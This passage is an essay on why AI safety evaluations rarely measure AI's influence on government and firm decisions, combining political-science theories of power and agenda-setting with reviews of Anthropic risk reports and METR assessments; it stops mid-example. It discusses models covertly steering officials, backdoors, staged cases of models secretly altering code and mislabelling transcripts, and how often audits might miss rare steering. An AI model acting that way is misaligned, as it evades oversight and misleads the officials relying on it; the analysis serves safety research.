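# Measuring the influence of AI on what governments and firms decide to do, and why safety evaluations rarely attempt it

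## What safety evaluations test and what strategic influence is

Governments and firms use AI systems to summarise evidence, draft briefings and suggest plans. Over months, that work can affect which problems an institution takes up, how it defines them, which options it weighs and how it ranks them. AI's effect on these four things is its strategic influence on the institution. Developers, governments and independent researchers run AI safety evaluations to find out whether a model is dangerous or unreliable. These tests seldom measure strategic influence. Most score a model on one bounded task or one conversation.

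The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on advanced AI, defines evaluations as systematic assessments of the "performance, capabilities, vulnerability, or potential impacts" of a model or system (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). A study of how AI affects a ministry's priorities would fit under potential impacts. The usual practice is narrower and can fairly be called "task-level evaluation".

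### Capability tests and propensity tests

Evaluators distinguish a model's capabilities, which are what it can do, from its propensities, which are what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) gives the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but favours a certain gender or age when it hands out responsibilities. The system could find the best assignments if those factors were absent, but its bias makes them unfair or inefficient, and a test of capability alone would not identify that cause.

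Capability tests typically score whether an AI completes a task, and they measure the task's difficulty by how long it would take a person. In February 2026, for example, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably finish some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. That figure is now out of date because models have since moved on to much longer tasks.

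The propensity test that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues built in the same month is more unusual. They started from the standard model in educational testing, in which the chance of passing an item rises with ability:

P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b the difficulty of the item, a the sharpness with which the item separates strong from weak, and σ an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. A propensity works differently, because too much caution can spoil a decision as surely as too little. So they gave each item a lower limit L and an upper limit U, and multiplied two curves:

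P(pass) = A · σ(a(θ − L)) · σ(a(U − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency. The first curve lowers the probability when θ is below L, the second lowers it when θ is above U, and A scales the result so that the peak is 1. One test item offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5. A reckless model chooses the chance of $500 and a timid one takes the $10, and both fail the item.

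The researchers wrote easy three-option questions, so that models would not fail for lack of skill, and gave them to six families of models they had pushed towards one tendency or its opposite. They then estimated the θ that best explained the passes and fails. Estimates from one set of questions predicted behaviour on other tasks, and predictions improved when the researchers combined propensities with capabilities. The four dimensions were risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on things one does not know. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (October 2026) adds further dimensions from psychometric work on AI.

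These tests score single answers. Others score a whole conversation, for instance to check whether a chatbot gives way to a user who keeps pressing it. Uplift studies come closer to strategic influence because they compare how people perform a task with and without a model, but they still measure only performance on a given task. *Eval Factsheets* (2025), a framework for documenting evaluations, includes an entry for scope, where testers state what they measured. Its examples include mathematical problem-solving, task accuracy and how easily developers can retrain the model, which are all facts about the model. To find out what happens to the priorities of an institution that uses the model, evaluators have to observe the institution as well.

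### Three accounts of power

Political scientists met a similar measurement problem long before AI, when they tried to establish who really steers a city or a legislature. Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, an article of 1957, began from the idea that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He then turned the idea into a subtraction. Let p₁ be the probability that B responds in a certain way if A acts, and p₂ the probability of the same response if A does not. The amount of A's power is

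M = p₁ − p₂

If the Senate would raise taxes with probability 0.4 after a televised appeal by the president and 0.1 without one, M is the difference, 0.3. M can also be negative, as in Dahl's example of a father whose request to mow the lawn reliably makes his son go swimming instead. The measure does not depend on what A intended, which makes it convenient for studying an AI adviser, whose intentions, if it has any, are hard to establish. Dahl limited his definition to relations among people, so applying it to software stretches it, but the same subtraction works for any source of advice.

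The hard part is estimating p₂, the counterfactual probability of what would have happened otherwise. Dahl also recognized that an observer can easily credit the wrong actor. In his example, a company president announces new policies and the top officials comply at once, but the head of the sales department had already proposed all of those policies to the president.

To study influence in an actual city, New Haven, Connecticut, Dahl needed something he could observe. Baldwin recounts in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that Dahl looked at decisions in urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, and judged the people who successfully initiated proposals to be the most influential. These were different people in each area, and Dahl concluded that no single elite ran the city.

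Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that some of the most effective power keeps matters from being raised, so it never shows up in a decision. In their best example, taken from Dahl's own material, a body called the CAC had not initiated or vetoed any of the New Haven mayor's proposals, and Dahl took this as a sign that it was virtually powerless. They replied that the CAC might instead be so powerful that the mayor never proposed anything it would oppose, which would leave the same record of decisions.

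In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) used the term "nondecision-making" for the practice of confining decisions to safe issues. They cited a study of a small town whose school administrators had real grievances but kept them quiet because they knew the leaders' values and the town's custom of deciding everything unanimously. Although nobody can observe a decision that did not happen, they argued that researchers can observe the grievance and the rules and habits that suppress it. This seems right, though it is harder than counting votes.

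Steven Lukes added a third account in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), in which people may never form the grievance because someone has shaped what they want and what they consider normal. This is the hardest of the three to test, because an outsider who says that contented people's real interests lie elsewhere needs an independent way of knowing those interests. Baldwin notes that Lukes later conceded that the first edition had wrongly treated people's interests as unitary, when they are multiple and conflict with one another.

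Textbooks present these as three faces of power, each deeper than the last. Baldwin thinks this is unfair to Dahl, whose 1957 definition already covers all three, and argues that the dispute was mostly about which observable signs to use. Baldwin's reading is more useful for measuring AI's influence. It is enough to define influence once, as the difference between what happens with the adviser and what would have happened without it. But looking for that difference only in open votes would miss much of it.

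### Kingdon's streams and the four places of influence

The three accounts do not explain how a matter gets as far as a decision. The best-known model of that is John Kingdon's multiple streams framework, from 1984. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it as a theory of policymaking under ambiguity, when there is more than one way to think about the same problem. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, sets out its parts:

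- the problem stream, in which people come to see a situation as something the government should deal with;
- the policy stream, in which analysts and experts develop proposals and assess whether they would work;
- the politics stream, made up of elections, lobbying and shifts in the public mood.

The streams develop more or less independently. An issue can get onto the agenda when they meet during a brief "policy window", which a crisis or a persistent advocate may open. Critics say the framework is too flexible to test easily, and later scholars have tried to attach measurable indicators to each stream. The framework also covers only how issues reach the agenda, and many that do never become policy. Kingdon wrote about governments, but he built on an older model of how organisations in general make choices, in which problems, solutions and decision-makers come together partly by chance,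 so the approach is also relevant to firms.

This literature points to four places where an adviser can influence a decision. Agenda-setting, which Bachrach and Baratz studied, determines which matters reach the people who decide, and in what order. Problem framing defines what kind of problem something is, and so which causes and remedies count as relevant. It belongs to Kingdon's problem stream, where Signé also places "problem brokers", people who work to have a matter seen as a public problem and so affect how others can use it. Over the years, officials can come to find one framing natural, which is some of what Lukes described. The option set is the list of alternatives that decision-makers see, and it comes from Kingdon's policy stream. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, whom Mallinson (2024) quotes in a lecture on agenda-setting, called the definition of alternatives the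 supreme instrument of power. The fourth place, ranking, is the order of preference among those alternatives, and it is closest to the open contests that Dahl studied.

An invented example shows how the four connect. A city council meets every January to set its priorities for the year. The chief of staff gives an AI model the departments' annual reports and 3,000 complaints from residents, and asks for a four-page memo.

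The agenda is the five matters the memo has room for, starting with late buses. Mould in rented flats, the subject of 240 complaints, is not on it, although nobody chose to suppress the issue. It was left out because the complaints went to three different departments and none of the reports has a chapter on them.

The memo then treats the late buses as a congestion problem. The transport department's report also mentions sixty vacant drivers' posts, so "staff shortage" would have been an equally accurate description. Because the memo focuses on congestion, its remedies all concern roads: priority for buses at traffic lights, a bus lane on the main street, and staggered school hours. It leaves out higher pay for drivers because that would not reduce congestion. Finally, the memo ranks the three remedies by cost per minute saved, which puts priority at traffic lights first. Ranking them by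 benefit to households without a car might have favoured the bus lane.

The councillors argue for two hours and vote six to three for the traffic lights. Every fact in the memo is correct. The minutes record a proper debate and an open vote, and the test Dahl used in New Haven would identify whoever proposed the motion as the influential person. Formal models of agenda power explain more exactly how a list can settle a vote. But suppose the probability that the council takes up the mould is 0.5 when last year's human analyst writes the memo and 0.1 when the model writes it. Then M is −0.4 for an issue that nobody in the room mentioned. In a real city, no one could observe these probabilities directly, because the council makes each January's decision only once.

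### Influence, adoption, persuasion and quality

Adoption is how much an institution uses AI. It is the easiest of these things to count, but it is a poor guide to the others. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* reports that Redbox, a chatbot the British government built for its officials, had over 6,000 users and 30,000 messages a week in summer 2025, a few months before the government began to wind it down. That is about five messages per user per week, and all of them could have been for minor tasks such as shortening an email. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper that he often spends one or two hours a day structuring his thoughts with a chatbot, asking it for two or three more ideas and repeating this four or five times. (His ministry, replying to a freedom of information request, stated that he had not used chatbots in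 his capacity as minister.) One such user may affect a government's decisions more than thousands of others do, but his heavy use may also have no influence, because he might have reached the same conclusions without the chatbot.

Persuasion is changing what somebody believes through communication. It often plays a part in ranking, where a good argument for the traffic lights may win over a doubtful councillor. Agenda-setting can work without persuasion. In the invented city, no councillor changed their mind about mould because they never had to think about it. Sometimes an adviser completely persuades one official, but the institution carries on as before because that official is outnumbered.

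Evidence about a model's output is also not enough to show influence. In small-scale tests, AlgorithmWatch found that changing the politician named in a request from centre-left to centre-right sometimes reversed which policy position the model presented as best supported by the evidence. This is a good reason to worry about how models rank policy positions, but the output influences a decision only if someone reads it and decides differently because of it.

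Bachrach and Baratz used "influence" for changing someone's course without threats and "power" for cases backed by sanctions. By that standard, an AI adviser has at most influence. They used "authority" for cases where people comply because a request seems reasonable by their own values, and many officials who follow a model's advice would say this describes them. Strategic influence includes these cases too, because they also change the institution's direction.

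Measuring strategic influence is separate from judging whether the advice was good, since a department may ignore excellent advice or reorganise itself because of poor advice. Nor is influence harmful in itself. Lukes at first defined power as acting against the interests of those subject to it, but Baldwin reports that he had abandoned this definition by 2005, with seat belts, teaching and parenting as counterexamples. If the model in the invented city had identified mould as the common subject of 240 complaints in three departments, and put it at the top of the memo after human staff had overlooked it for years, its strategic influence would have been just as large, and most tenants would have welcomed it.

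Human advisers also have this kind of influence. Kingdon's successors count lobbyists and interest groups among the visible advocates who push issues through a policy window, and analysts and academics among the hidden ones. Consultants choose which options to present, and a chief of staff decides what the mayor reads first. A city that stops using AI still gets a memo from an analyst, who has habits and blind spots too. The fair comparison for the model is therefore usually that analyst's memo.

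## Why safety evaluations are built around tasks

Evaluators have practical reasons for testing models on tasks. They can score a task, run it before the model's release, and repeat it on the next model. Influence on decisions is harder to test, because evaluators cannot observe their customers' meetings and strategic questions have no agreed right answers. Evaluators also worry most about sudden disasters, and laws and company policies mostly direct them to risks other than influence on decisions. All of these reasons carry some weight, but several explain less than they seem to.

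### Marking, timing and comparison

Safety evaluations are built around tasks because a task has a result that people can check and easily compare with a threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), an assessment of catastrophic risks that the AI developer issued in February, contains several such results. Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, solved an average of 21.24 of 45 hard software problems. It scored 0.613 on research tasks that resemble the work of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would rule out a model being equivalent to an entry-level researcher, so this test could no longer rule that out.

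However, the line was based on the test designer's judgment, and Anthropic also asked 16 of its technical staff whether the model, with better tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. None of them thought this more likely than not. The main gaps they named were that the model could not manage a week of ambiguous work by itself and did not know enough about the organisation to weigh priorities. Their estimates of the model's productivity boost ranged from 30% to 700%, so this kind of survey is imprecise, but it revealed a weakness in setting priorities that the test score of 0.613 did not show.

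METR (2026), an independent evaluation group, found something similar in June with a later model, Claude Mythos 5. METR ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model completed some that every public model METR had tested before had failed. But on a more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. Evaluators can therefore see how a model sets priorities if they give it sufficiently open-ended work. However, they have no standard score for this, and neither the survey nor the research task shows what an institution would do with the model's advice.

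Evaluators have little time before a release. For its evaluation of the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. A change in a ministry's priorities might take a year to appear, so pre-release tests can reasonably leave out strategic influence. But the lack of time before release does not explain why evaluators do so little afterwards. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco) describes a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which found that tests before release had become increasingly sophisticated while monitoring after release remained underdeveloped. Those who do this monitoring do not yet share a common terminology.

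Evidence that takes longer to gather, such as a year-long study of a government department, could feed into periodic reports that cover more than one model. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover all of its models together, and in February the company expected to publish one every three to six months. METR (2026) concluded in its progress report for June that, for misalignment risks, periodic assessments of a whole company look much more promising than the usual assessment of one model at its public release.

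The harder problem is that models change faster than institutions. Anthropic's February analysis centred on Opus 4.6, and by August the company was mainly assessing Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. A study of one department that began in February would have had to continue through several models, and could not have attributed its result to any one of them. It could still have measured what difference AI advice made over the year, which is what matters to the department.

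Task tests also let evaluators compare models, because every model gets the same questions. Two ministries, by contrast, differ in their staff, their ministers and the crises they face, so it is hard to attribute a difference between them to their AI models. Gasser and colleagues understand why people want comparable scores, because regulators look for definite thresholds and organisations choosing between AI tools want similar ratings for each. But combining several measures into a single score hides cases where a model has improved on one and got worse on another. In the invented example of the city council, two models could get the same mark for accuracy and still put different problems at the top of the memo. The choice of model would then change what the council spent its year on, but the scores would not show this.

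A task that is easy to mark is also easy to train on. OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 technical report that several standard benchmarks had accidentally got into the model's training data. Gasser and colleagues, who recount this case, call the general problem a measurement trap, in which a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. They go too far in writing that models learn from an evaluation while it is under way, because a model's weights do not normally change during a test. Developers adapt to the test later, when they train the next version. A measure of strategic influence could become less reliable in the same way if developers began to train for it, so the problem is a reason to change tests regularly rather than a weakness specific to tasks.

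### What evaluators look for and what they can see

Before testing a model, evaluators usually write a threat model, which describes how the AI could cause harm. Anthropic's February report has four: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, sabotage by AI models, and automated research that advances fast enough to upset the balance of power. The company defines catastrophic risks as the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, concerned the risk that AI agents inside those companies would start running outside their developers' control.

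Most of these threats involve an act that an investigator could later identify, such as the release of a pathogen or the theft of a model. It makes sense to spend scarce effort on irreversible harms, and a council that misses the mould this January can take it up the following year. But severe harm can also occur without a dramatic act. A government might neglect a growing danger for years because it was always near the bottom of the briefing, and none of those briefings would look like an incident. Anthropic accepts part of this point, since automated research is gradual and the company's account of sabotage includes interference with government decisions.

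Developers also cannot see much of what their customers do. Anthropic wrote that it knew less about how outsiders used its models than about how its own staff did, and that it had limited visibility into government use. Few ministries would want an AI company, perhaps a foreign one, to read their drafts. Secrecy therefore explains why developers do not measure their models' influence on governments, but not why governments do not measure it, since they have the drafts and minutes themselves. The research institute RAND has called for agencies to carry out evaluations.

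Strategy is also hard to grade. Two competent transport planners could disagree for years about whether a city should build a bus lane or change its traffic lights. The propensity test with the sums of money avoided this difficulty because its designers fixed the probabilities and payoffs in advance, but a minister choosing between housing and flood defences is not given these figures.

The lack of an answer key is a serious obstacle to judging whether a model gives good strategic advice, but much less of one to measuring its influence. Dahl's subtraction compares what an institution does with the adviser and without it, which doesn't require knowing which choice was right. If a council would have taken up the issue of mould with one memo and not with the other, the memo made a difference, even if both choices were defensible. Evaluators need an answer key only to decide whether that difference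 was harmful.

### What laws and company frameworks ask for

The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories that develop the most advanced models to always assess four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. On its page of voluntary commitments, Anthropic describes a compliance framework that covers the same four. Strategic influence is not among them, but the code also asks signatories to look for other systemic risks from their models, so a company could add it to its own assessment.

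Of the risks that safety evaluations cover, harmful manipulation is the closest to influence on institutional decisions, and researchers have run many experiments on how well AI persuades people. But a model can change what an institution does without manipulating anyone, as in the example of the memo in the invented city.

Other rules are further from covering AI's influence on decisions. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A slow change in a government's priorities would rarely meet that definition, however much harm it did. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) suggested that developers test their models against four listed categories of risk, publish a summary of the results and issue a risk report at least every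 six months. The US government also has a framework for new models, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reported in October that the administration had not made it public. Outsiders therefore cannot check what the administration asks developers to test.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep monitoring high-risk systems after release and to report serious incidents. But if a system's influence keeps an item off an agenda, that does not count as an incident, so it would not be reported. NIST's report on monitoring may offer a better basis for measuring this kind of influence, since one of its six categories is monitoring large-scale impacts, which would probably include strategic influence.

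Rules only partly explain why safety evaluations rarely measure AI's influence on decisions. Lawmakers can hardly demand a test that nobody knows how to run, and a company has little reason to develop an expensive test that no customer or regulator wants. Requirements could change this, but only if evaluators first had a measure worth requiring.

### Anthropic's pathway on government decisions

Anthropic's work on sabotage comes close to assessing strategic influence. The company defines sabotage as a model using powerful access inside an organisation, on its own initiative, to exploit or tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. In February it described eight main pathways to sabotage, the last of which was "decision sabotage within major governments". Its pilot report on Claude Opus 4 from the previous October also included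 a government pathway (Anthropic, 2025).

On this pathway, a model that can "shape the information and ideas that reach important decision-makers" uses that opportunity to influence government actions for its own ends, such as gaining more freedom to act. This covers both agenda-setting and the option set, but Anthropic counts it as sabotage only if the model's own interests motivate it.

Anthropic treated the pathway as important. It believed that the largest risk of sabotage came from the use of its models at AI developers, and that governments accounted for a large majority of the remaining risk. It also thought that, to succeed, a model would need to choose what to show officials and their advisers across many conversations, without becoming so obvious that someone raised the alarm. It rated the necessary frequency of action as high and the complexity as moderate.

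It then weighed three things that keep the risk down. It rated only one as strong, which was that Opus 4.6 had no consistent propensity to sabotage government decisions. It based this on its general assessment of the model's behaviour and on "a few very lightweight assessments", which gave it no reason to expect different tendencies when a government used the model to manage information. Anthropic found the lack of propensity "largely sufficient to rule out risk", because the pathway requires the model to act often and in many contexts. It made an exception for backdoors, hidden behaviours that an adversary might plant in a model. It thought a successful attack unlikely, but admitted that it knew too little about government use to test for backdoors under realistic conditions.

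The report also describes a test of Claude Gov, a version of the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic had adjusted to refuse fewer requests in classified government work. An automated audit, in which another AI model probes the one under test, found little or no change in deception and sabotage. Claude Gov cooperated more often with tasks that would normally count as misuse, sometimes beyond what Anthropic had intended. The reported results are useful for judging a model in a security agency, but they do not cover which problems Claude Gov would put at the top of a briefing or which options it would leave out.

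Anthropic gave a moderate rating to the limits on what governments let AI do. It argued that governments, especially legislatures, are slow to adopt new technology, and that AI models did not have a public reputation for high reliability. This argument is plausible for formal procedures but much less so for individual officials. A minister can consult a chatbot every day, as Germany's digital minister has described doing, without the ministry changing its procedures. AI's reputation can also improve quickly, and a more reliable model would then have more influence. Anthropic gave monitoring only a weak rating, because it can observe much less of what happens at a customer than in its own offices. It still thought the customer would have a fairly good chance of noticing clumsy or inexplicable recommendations.

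Anthropic's conclusion also assumed that no major government depends on Claude so much that the model could strongly sway high-stakes decisions. The company listed this among the claims that could fail and so make the report inapplicable to future models. It said the claim would be undermined by credible evidence that a major government where Claude is deployed relies in this way on any system based on a large language model. A government's reliance on a competitor's model would therefore be enough to put the assessment in doubt, presumably because it would show that governments had become willing to rely on AI to that extent.

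Anthropic deserves credit for stating the assumption and what would overturn it, but the test is vague. The company gave numbers for several other claims in the same list, such as a score above 60% on a particular sabotage test, or fewer than 25 technical staff able to see what a model was doing, but it gave none for reliance by governments. Suppose officials in a finance ministry have a model write the first draft of every briefing, then correct the drafts and sign them. The minister reads only the signed versions. One observer would call this heavy reliance, while another would say the staff still decide everything themselves. To settle this, someone would have to find out how often the model's draft determined what the minister considered.

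Anthropic did not assign anyone to do that. It says it sees little of what governments do with its models, so the evidence would probably have to come from a journalist, an auditor or the government itself. If nobody looks for that evidence, the assumption will seem to hold even if it is false.

### The August report and METR's review

The government pathway has not appeared consistently since February. In April, Anthropic published a risk update on Claude Mythos Preview that listed six pathways, none of them about governments. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists eight again, and the last is now called "undermining decisions within major governments". The company also renamed the whole threat model from sabotage to misalignment in high-stakes settings. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) that the company had raised its estimate of the risk from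 "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

Anthropic also restructured much of the argument. In February, it had weighed separate mitigating factors for governments. In August, it built the case on eight numbered claims that apply across pathways, followed by shorter assessments of each pathway. Part of the fifth claim covers use by outside customers. Anthropic argues that catastrophic harm from this use is unlikely compared with harm from use inside the company, and "somewhat likely to be mitigated", because outsiders probably use the models less and more cautiously. This is close to the February argument that governments adopt technology slowly, and it has the same weakness, because a few uses can matter a great deal if they decide what a cabinet discusses.

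A change in the definition of misalignment matters more for strategic influence. In February, Anthropic said the harm might come from a model's "more innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations, as well as from dangerous goals. The August version explicitly excludes honest mistakes, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*. It defines misalignment as a property of a computation inside the model. A computation is misaligned if it could affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave.

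The memo in the invented city would easily pass this test, since no reasonable person would call it unethical to follow the departments' own reports. Under the August definition there is no misalignment, and so no risk to count, even though mould is no longer on the council's agenda.

Anthropic also claims that its threat modelling is sufficient, meaning that the risk from anything outside the eight pathways is low. Mowshowitz disagrees, arguing that when a company lists dangers and explains how it has dealt with each, readers learn little about any danger missing from the list. He seems to be right. Influence without bad intent is missing from Anthropic's list, although much of it would fall far short of the catastrophes that the report is about.

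In October, METR published an outside assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They started before Anthropic announced closer access for outside evaluators. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

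Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

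This verdict concerns misalignment as a whole, but it also matters for governments. In February, Anthropic's case on government decisions rested mainly on the model's tendencies. If the risk is low mainly because models are not yet capable enough, it will rise as they improve, even if their tendencies stay the same. Officials will probably also give more work to more capable models, which would weaken the assumption that use is limited.

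### How far the propensity argument reaches

The argument from propensity is stronger than the phrase "very lightweight assessments" suggests. A model could rarely change a government's policy with one slanted briefing, because officials have other sources and advisers. To have a large effect, it would have to push in the same direction in many conversations, with different people and on different subjects. A tendency that shows up in so many real conversations should also show up in tests.

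Some invented numbers make this clearer. Suppose that a model steers in a share q of relevant conversations, that an audit recognises steering with probability d when it happens, and that the auditors run n independent test conversations. The chance that they notice nothing is

P(nothing noticed) = (1 − qd)ⁿ

If the model steers in 5% of conversations and the audit recognises one case in five, each test has a 1% chance of detecting the steering (qd = 0.01), and the chance that 500 tests all miss it is about 0.7%. Even a mediocre audit would almost certainly catch it. The model could hide by steering less often, but it would then achieve less, and occasional misconduct would not add up to a consistent policy. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues have observed frontier models covertly changing code and mislabelling transcripts to shape later outcomes, but these were staged simulations, and a few such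 episodes do not amount to a persistent plan to steer a government.

The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real government work and that the auditors recognise steering when they see it. If the tests are unrealistic, q may be lower in the audit than in the ministry, and Anthropic conceded that it had limited knowledge of such work. If the auditors would recognise only one case in a thousand, because the steering consists of leaving out an option that no one expected, the chance that they notice nothing in 500 tests rises from 0.7% to about 97.5%.

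The argument fails altogether for influence without intent. A model's ordinary habits can change what an institution does. For example, the model might favour problems that come with good statistics, or remedies whose costs are easy to calculate. A habit like this can appear in nearly every conversation, so q is close to 1. But an audit for deception and sabotage is not designed to flag it, so d is close to 0, and more tests of the same kind would not help. Anthropic treated the need for frequent, consistent action as an obstacle to a scheming model, but it does not limit a habit, because a model that thousands of officials use will repeat the habit without any plan.

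Propensity tests could look for such habits, as they already do for risk aversion. Anthropic's own audits have found at least one. The company reports anecdotally that its models tend to show a more positive view of Anthropic and its leadership than of other leading AI developers. It judged that this was not a propensity to sabotage, which is probably correct. But a procurement office that asked such a model to shortlist AI suppliers might well choose a different supplier as a result, and an audit for sabotage would not detect this.

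## How accurate advice can still change an institution's direction

A briefing whose figures are all correct would get full marks on a test of accuracy, but it can still change a decision, because decisions also depend on which proposals come to a vote, in what order, and how much the readers find out for themselves. Economists and political scientists worked out several of these effects for human officials long before anyone used AI to draft a plan. None of the effects requires a false statement, and some do not require the adviser to have a goal.

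### One draft, take it or leave it

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied votes on public spending. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget that residents can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that the official does not control, such as last year's budget or zero. They assumed that everyone votes, and that each voter has a favourite level of spending and likes a budget less the further it is above or below that level. They also assumed that the official knows what the voters want and prefers the largest budget that can pass.

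Suppose that the nine councillors of the invented city are deciding how much to spend on buses. Spending is now $30 million and will stay there if they reject the draft in front of them. The median councillor wants to spend $50 million, four colleagues want more and four want less. Each of them minds overspending by a given amount exactly as much as underspending by it. The median councillor therefore accepts a draft of x million if

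|x − 50| ≤ |30 − 50| = 20

which means anything from 30 to 70. The four who want more than 50 also prefer 70 to 30, so a draft at 70 passes by five votes to four. (At exactly 70 the median councillor is indifferent, which Romer and Rosenthal count as a yes.) At 71 it fails.

Every figure in the $70 million draft can be correct, including the price of the buses and the passenger forecast. But if councillors could propose amendments, one of them could propose $50 million. That would beat $70 million with the votes of the median councillor and the four who want less, and it would beat $30 million with the votes of the median councillor and the four who want more. No other figure could defeat it. The extra $20 million came entirely from the rule that the council could vote on only one draft.

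The official gains more when the fallback is worse. If current spending were $10 million, a draft at $90 million could pass, but if it were $40 million, the limit would be $60 million. If spending were already $50 million or more, the official's best option would be to leave it unchanged. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a town replacing an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will approve spending on the new one, although the same new bridge would be best under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis in either case.

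Oregon's school budgets provide some evidence for this. Before 1987, a school district whose voters rejected its budget often fell back to very low spending, or to none. From 1987 to 1990, the fallback was at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this safety net sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with a low fallback. This finding supports the theory's central prediction, though only for schools in one state. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, acknowledged that the theory puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process.

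The theory only partly fits an AI adviser, which probably has no wish for large budgets and does not know how the councillors will vote. But its drafting habits still determine what the council spends, because any draft between 30 and 70 would pass. If the AI tends to copy what similar cities spend, and they spend 65, the council will spend 65. If it tends to add a little to last year's figure, the council will spend 32.

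The theory also requires that nobody can propose a rival draft, but most councils allow amendments. Writing one is still difficult, because a councillor who wants to spend $50 million cannot just change the total and must also work out new routes, a timetable and staffing. A councillor with access to AI could have a costed alternative the same afternoon. Whether AI strengthens or weakens the power of the first draft therefore depends partly on who can use it.

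### The order of the votes

When the choice is a single number, the council has a figure that a majority prefers to every other. Choices among different projects may have no such winner. Suppose that a committee of three is choosing among the remedies for late buses, and that its members rank them as follows:

- Ahmed: traffic lights, bus lane, drivers' pay
- Brown: bus lane, drivers' pay, traffic lights
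- Costa: drivers' pay, traffic lights, bus lane

Ahmed and Costa prefer the traffic lights to the bus lane. Ahmed and Brown prefer the bus lane to higher pay. Brown and Costa prefer higher pay to the traffic lights. Each remedy therefore loses a majority vote to one of the others.

If the committee votes on two remedies and then puts the winner against the one left over, the order decides the result. It still does so if the members look ahead and vote with the last round in mind, although the winner changes:

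| Remedy that enters last | Winner if members vote for what they like at each step | Winner if members look ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers' pay | Drivers' pay | Bus lane |
| Traffic lights | Traffic lights | Drivers' pay |
| Bus lane | Bus lane | Traffic lights |

In the first row, Ahmed likes the traffic lights best but can see that they would lose to higher pay in the last round. He therefore votes for the bus lane at the start, and it wins.

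Leaving out a remedy can influence the decision just as much. The invented memo omitted drivers' pay, and this committee picks the traffic lights from the two remedies that remain. If the memo had omitted the traffic lights instead, the committee would have picked the bus lane. A fact-checker could not say which memo represented the committee's wishes correctly, because no remedy is the favourite of a majority.

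Circles like this become common once a policy has several parts that can each vary, such as spending on buses and on housing. *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) showed that with two or more such parts, a chain of majority votes can almost always lead from any policy to any other. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) proved this for a much wider range of preferences. This holds if people's preferences are continuous (they do not jump when a policy changes slightly) and no two people have the same preferences over any small range of policies. The chain can even end at a policy that everyone likes less than some alternative.

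This gives whoever sets the agenda unlimited power only under strong assumptions, which Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) set out in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*. The setter must know everyone's preferences, and voters must support a proposal they like only slightly better. The setter must also be free to hold as many votes as necessary and to put the status quo into the first vote. Parliaments in the British and American tradition normally put the status quo last, so the final policy must beat it directly, and the setter can do no better than make one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Even without that rule, Feld and colleagues found that moving a group away from the centre of its members' wishes usually takes an impractically long agenda or proposals that swing wildly back and forth.

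Voters who look ahead are a further obstacle if the setter must fix the list of proposals in advance. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, asked what happens when the setter can instead choose each proposal after seeing the last vote. In their example, the setter likes policy w best, then x, y and z, and z is in force. The three voters rank the policies like this:

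- Voter 1: z, w, x, y
- Voter 2: x, y, z, w
- Voter 3: y, z, w, x

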